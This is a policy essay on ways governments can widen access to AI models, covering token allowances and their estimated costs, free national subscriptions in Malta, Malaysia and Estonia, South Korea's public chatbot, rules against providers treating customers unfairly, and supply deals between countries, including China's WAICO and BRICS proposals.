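Poorer people can still have access to a model whose weights are private. A government can pay for their use, regulate the company that hosts the model, or negotiate with other countries for reliable access. It can also offer a weaker public model that anyone may use for free.

| Measure | Barrier it lowers | Who pays | Who still misses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token allowance | Price | Taxpayers or AI companies | People without a device or connection |
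| National subscription deal | Price, and skill if it includes a course | The government, the AI company or both | People outside the chosen group |
| Public compute and models | Price, compute, sometimes language | Taxpayers and local companies | People who need a frontier model |
| Ban on unfair treatment | Rules set by developers | Developers | Anyone who can't afford the normal price |
| Supply agreement | Rules set abroad, scarce compute | Governments and data-centre investors | Countries with little to offer in return |
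| Shared open models and training | Price, language, skill | Mostly China so far | Countries without computing power |

### A token allowance for every American

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, wants Congress to guarantee everyone a minimum amount of AI use. In an essay for Tech Policy Press, he proposes an AI Access Fund. The Treasury would negotiate bulk prices with certified companies, and each person would get a monthly allowance to spend with any of them. The money could come from a charge on the revenue of large frontier developers, or from the Universal Service Fund, which already subsidises phone and internet connections.

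Frazier expects unequal access to AI to decide who wins disputes. He cites a finding that legal representation lowers people's chance of losing a removal case by 35 percentage points, and a study in which law professors comparing answers to complex legal questions preferred AI's to other professors' 75 percent of the time. He concludes that a good model could help people who can't afford a lawyer. Neither finding tests that directly, because the first concerns human lawyers and the second relies on professors, who could recognise a good answer more easily than someone without legal training.

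Under Frazier's plan, people could take their tokens to any certified provider, much as they choose a bank. This is his answer to the objection that the allowance would subsidize a few AI companies. It is also why he prefers his plan to the "Universal Basic Compute" proposed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, which would give every citizen a share of one company's model. He also rejects Mark Zuckerberg's idea of distributing AI through auctions, because an auction would not guarantee anyone access.

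Letting people choose their provider would make providers compete, but most of the money could still go to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google if people choose companies they already know. The result would depend largely on whether the government also certified small companies that host open-weight models.

The allowance would also work better if it were set in dollars rather than tokens, because a token's price depends on the model and some languages need more tokens than others for the same text.

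### What might an allowance cost?

Frazier gives no budget, so the following is only an illustration. In *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, Nam (2026) assumes that users of a planned Korean chatbot will ask four questions a day and get 500-token answers. At that rate, if each question also has 500 tokens of input, an adult uses 730,000 input tokens and 730,000 output tokens a year.

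yearly cost = adults × 0.73 × (input price + output price)

The frontier model in the table costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, like Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The cheaper model costs $2 and $10, like Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6.2 Sol.

| | Frontier model | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| One adult | $35 | $9 |
| United States, 270 million adults | $9.5 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Share of US GDP | 0.03% | 0.01% |
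| Nigeria, 120 million adults | $4.2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Share of Nigerian GDP | 1.8% | 0.5% |

The United States could easily afford either version. For Nigeria, even the cheaper one would be a serious expense, and many of the adults in the calculation have no internet connection.

The bill would be much lower if the government paid only for tokens people used. About 31 percent of working-age Americans used AI in early 2026, and if only that share of adults used the allowance, the frontier version would cost about $3 billion. Long chats and models that generate many intermediate steps before answering would raise the cost.

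Agents would raise the budget sharply. If every American adult ran one five-million-token task a month, the yearly bill at list prices would be about $181 billion with the frontier model and $45 billion with the cheaper one. An affordable allowance could therefore pay for everyday advice, but it wouldn't let a small restaurant use agents as heavily as a large competitor does.

The Universal Service Fund spends roughly $8 billion a year, less than the frontier chat allowance would cost. Diverting its money to the allowance could also leave some people with free tokens but no internet connection to use them.

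### Free subscriptions for citizens and students

Malta offers residents aged 14 and over a free year of either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal if they complete three short AI courses. More than 29,000 people started in the first seven weeks and 15,839 finished, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026).

By early November, about 50,000 people had applied and 32,000 had finished, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. Those who finished make up roughly 6 percent of the population, a lot for a voluntary course. But as with free university courses, the people who sign up may already have the most education and spare time. The published figures don't break participants down by income or schooling, or show how much people use their subscriptions.

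Maltese taxpayers also can't tell whether they got a good deal, because the government refuses to publish its contract with OpenAI. It argues that the contract contains commercially sensitive information, though it offered to let an opposition member of parliament read it in confidence.

Malaysia offers less to each person. People aged 18 to 30 who finish a course get three months of a mainstream AI subscription, according to TMTPost's *马来西亚拟推出“全民人工智能计划”*. The age limit excludes older workers, including those who have lost jobs to automation. Abd. Halim (2026) reports in *100,000 lagi langganan AI percuma untuk anak muda* that the government planned about 100,000 subscriptions and added another 100,000 in October after strong demand.

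Estonia has given nearly 20,000 tenth and eleventh graders free access to ChatGPT, according to PCWPlus' *Ingyenes ChatGPT hozzáférést biztosít húszezer diáknak Észtország*. The country treats this as an experiment in how AI changes education. The result will be most useful if researchers also test what the students can do without AI.

Governments and universities can buy access for far less than individuals pay. In September, OpenAI waived its licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, for US federal, state, local and tribal governments and halved their usage charges (OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*). The University of California's campus licence reportedly costs $1.2 million a year for about 565,000 students and staff, or around $2 per person per year (Faisal (2026), in *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex*). Such low prices may be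 meant to attract future customers.

### What happens when the free year ends?

In India, for example, OpenAI began giving users a free year of its Go plan on November 4, 2025. The plan then renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). In August, OpenAI decided to show ads to Indian users on the Free and Go plans, so advertisers have begun to cover part of the cost (Gupta (2026), in *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*).

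Some people who try to cancel ChatGPT Go are reportedly offered three months at ₹99 a month. Kanchwala's *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* explains that the offer may appear after they complain about the price and name Google's Gemini as their alternative. Competition therefore seems to give users some protection, but only if they know to threaten to leave.

A year of free use also makes leaving harder, because people have saved their chats and learned how one service works. Governments could make it easier by insisting that free subscriptions end without automatic payment and that users can take their data elsewhere.

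People may also claim a free plan but never learn to use it well. More than 20,000 American veterans and departing servicemembers claimed a free year of ChatGPT Plus, while training sessions reached nearly 1,000 members of the military community (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Plus for veterans and servicemembers* (2026)). Many of those who had no training may have managed well on their own. Malta avoids the problem by requiring the course first, but this shuts out people who can't finish it. A government could instead give everyone the subscription and send short, practical advice, like the three emails that raised exam results in Gallegos's trial.

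### South Korea's public chatbot

South Korea is about to give its whole population free chatbots with no usage limits. Teams led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao will launch the services on December 15, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). People will also be able to use them to deal with government agencies.

Han (2026) reports in *Can AI be a public utility?* that the South Korean state is supplying up to 512 Nvidia B200 chips this year and plans to cover operating costs from 2027. Officials compare AI skills to arithmetic and reading the Korean alphabet. The scheme is due to run through 2030 (Stan, 2026, *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*), which gives users more security than a one-year subscription.

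Whether 512 chips are enough depends on how people use them. Nam calculates that 256 chips running a mid-sized model could serve 18.4 million people a day, so 512 could serve about 37 million. The government estimates that 23 million Koreans use generative AI, and most of them already have a foreign service. But Nam's figure assumes that each user gets four short answers a day and that peak demand is six times the average.

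The government also wants to give every citizen an agent. The agent task priced earlier produces half a million output tokens, the same number as 1,000 of Nam's chatbot answers, or 250 days of chatting. Either the budget will have to grow substantially or the unlimited service will need limits.

The scheme also requires that at least half of the models in each service be Korean models trained from scratch, and that at least 30 percent of use go to models from other Korean companies. Several of these companies have been building models under a separate government-led project. SK Telecom's A.X K1 has 500 billion parameters. A large model serves fewer people per chip, but a small one may struggle with complicated requests.

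Leicht has warned about this kind of policy. He thinks countries other than the United States and China have almost no chance of building frontier models, and that governments that back national champions tend to push businesses and officials into using inferior products. Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, says the new services will match the quality of global ones, which independent testers will soon be able to check. Koreans can still use ChatGPT or Claude, so a mediocre public service would mostly hurt people who can't pay for anything better, and even they would have one more option.

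A public model may bring a modest gain in Korea because leading models already handle Korean very well. It could do more in a country whose languages those models handle badly. Such a country could adapt an open-weight model, as Singapore did, instead of starting from scratch.

Korea also can't guarantee that people will benefit from AI. In *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (2026), Henry Haggard writes that access is the part a government can decide to provide. What people gain depends on how AI changes both their jobs and the decisions that employers, banks and officials make about them.

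### Rules against unfair treatment

Many people reach a model through another company's product, such as a coding tool or a medical app. The companies that make these products often compete with the developer whose model they pay to use. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut the coding company Windsurf off from Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy it. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was joining a rival.

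In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) want to ban such cut-offs. Under their proposal, developers couldn't unjustly discriminate between customers in price, speed or quality, favour their own apps, or use customers' data to copy their products. American law placed similar duties on railways and later on telegraph and telephone companies.

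The rule would cost taxpayers little beyond enforcement and could keep more products on the market, but nobody has tested it on AI models. The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes similar bans on large platforms, but the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

Regulators would have to decide what counts as unjust. Anthropic stopped outside agent software from drawing on its subscriptions but let its own agents continue. A competitor could call that favouritism, while Anthropic might answer that its own software costs less to serve. A badly written rule could also do harm. If developers had to charge everyone the same price, Google might have to end its cheaper plan in India.

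Most people with little money would benefit only indirectly. The proposal targets developers that hold back their competitors, so a company could presumably still sell faster answers to anyone willing to pay more.

### Agreements between countries

The American restrictions of 2026 gave foreign governments good reason to want more than an ordinary customer contract. Leicht recommends "compute for access" deals, in which a country hosts or helps pay for data centres in return for guaranteed use of frontier models. He distinguishes three dangers that require different protections.

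| Danger | What Leicht recommends |
|---|---|
| The supplier raises prices or offers a worse model | Software that can switch between suppliers |
| Chips run short and the supplier serves others first | Contracts with data centres in several countries, and some at home |
| A foreign government cuts off access | Secure domestic systems for essential work, and a weaker model from an ally as a fallback |

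No contract fully protects a country from being cut off. A data centre in Norway is of little use if the US government orders the developer to stop serving Norwegians. Leicht accepts this and argues that complete independence would be too expensive. He sees a role here for developers behind the frontier, such as France's Mistral, provided governments don't mistake them for a replacement for frontier developers.

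Forethought, a research organisation, suggests ways to make the supplier lose more if it cuts off access. Countries could use AI heavily enough to be important customers, buy large stakes in AI companies, and insist on the same commercial terms as American firms. As a last resort, countries that make chips or chip-making equipment could threaten to sell to China instead. Forethought admits that such a threat is far outside mainstream politics today. It could also backfire if it led the United States to trust those countries less.

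Forethought is more hopeful about what access would achieve. A company needs factories, skilled workers and trusted suppliers to profit from AI, and most of these are outside the United States. If AI developers have to compete on price, much of the gain could go to the countries that have these resources. But by the same reasoning, a poor country with few factories and few trained workers would gain less from the same agreement.

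OpenAI already makes deals with governments through its OpenAI for Countries programme. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) says the programme helps partners build AI infrastructure on "US-led rails" and describes AI models as a form of soft power. So the programme serves American influence as well as its partners' needs.

Its newest partner is Chile, which signed a memorandum of understanding in November. OpenAI will help train civil servants and support startups, with backing from a US Commerce Department export programme. That could address a lack of skills, but such memorandums are usually not binding, so this one may not protect Chile's supply in a dispute with Washington.

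### What China offered and what its partners agreed

China presents itself as an alternative supplier. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Ten of the signatories are African and twelve are Asian, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended and called open source an important way to spread AI's abilities (Caixin's *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立 29个创始成员国签署协定* (2026)).

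The members of the World AI Cooperation Organization have broad aims of promoting cooperation and making AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Chinese state news agency's account doesn't mention any chips, money or training places that a poor member could count on.

In September, Xi Jinping made a more specific offer at a summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. He proposed an open-source AI zone for the members, along with training and cooperation on using AI in industry. But AIthropology Lab points out in *开放不等于共享* (2026) that the summit's New Delhi Declaration did not adopt the zone as a joint project. The members agreed to make AI resources easier to get, promote safe and inclusive technology, and work together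 on research. They also warned that AI could misuse or misrepresent the knowledge and heritage of groups underrepresented in its training data.

India hosted the summit but is not a founding member of WAICO. India cooperates with China but also competes with it for influence over AI in developing countries, so BRICS members may struggle to agree on shared infrastructure.

China's partners could use open models without permission from Washington or Beijing, and training would help them adapt those models to local needs. But many partners still lack the chips to run the best ones. A country that rents chips from China replaces one foreign supplier with another, although it could move the model elsewhere.

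China will chair BRICS in 2027 and host the next summit, which gives it a chance to turn the zone into a real project. Members can already download Chinese models without joining anything, so the zone would add most if it also gave them computing power and trained people to use it.
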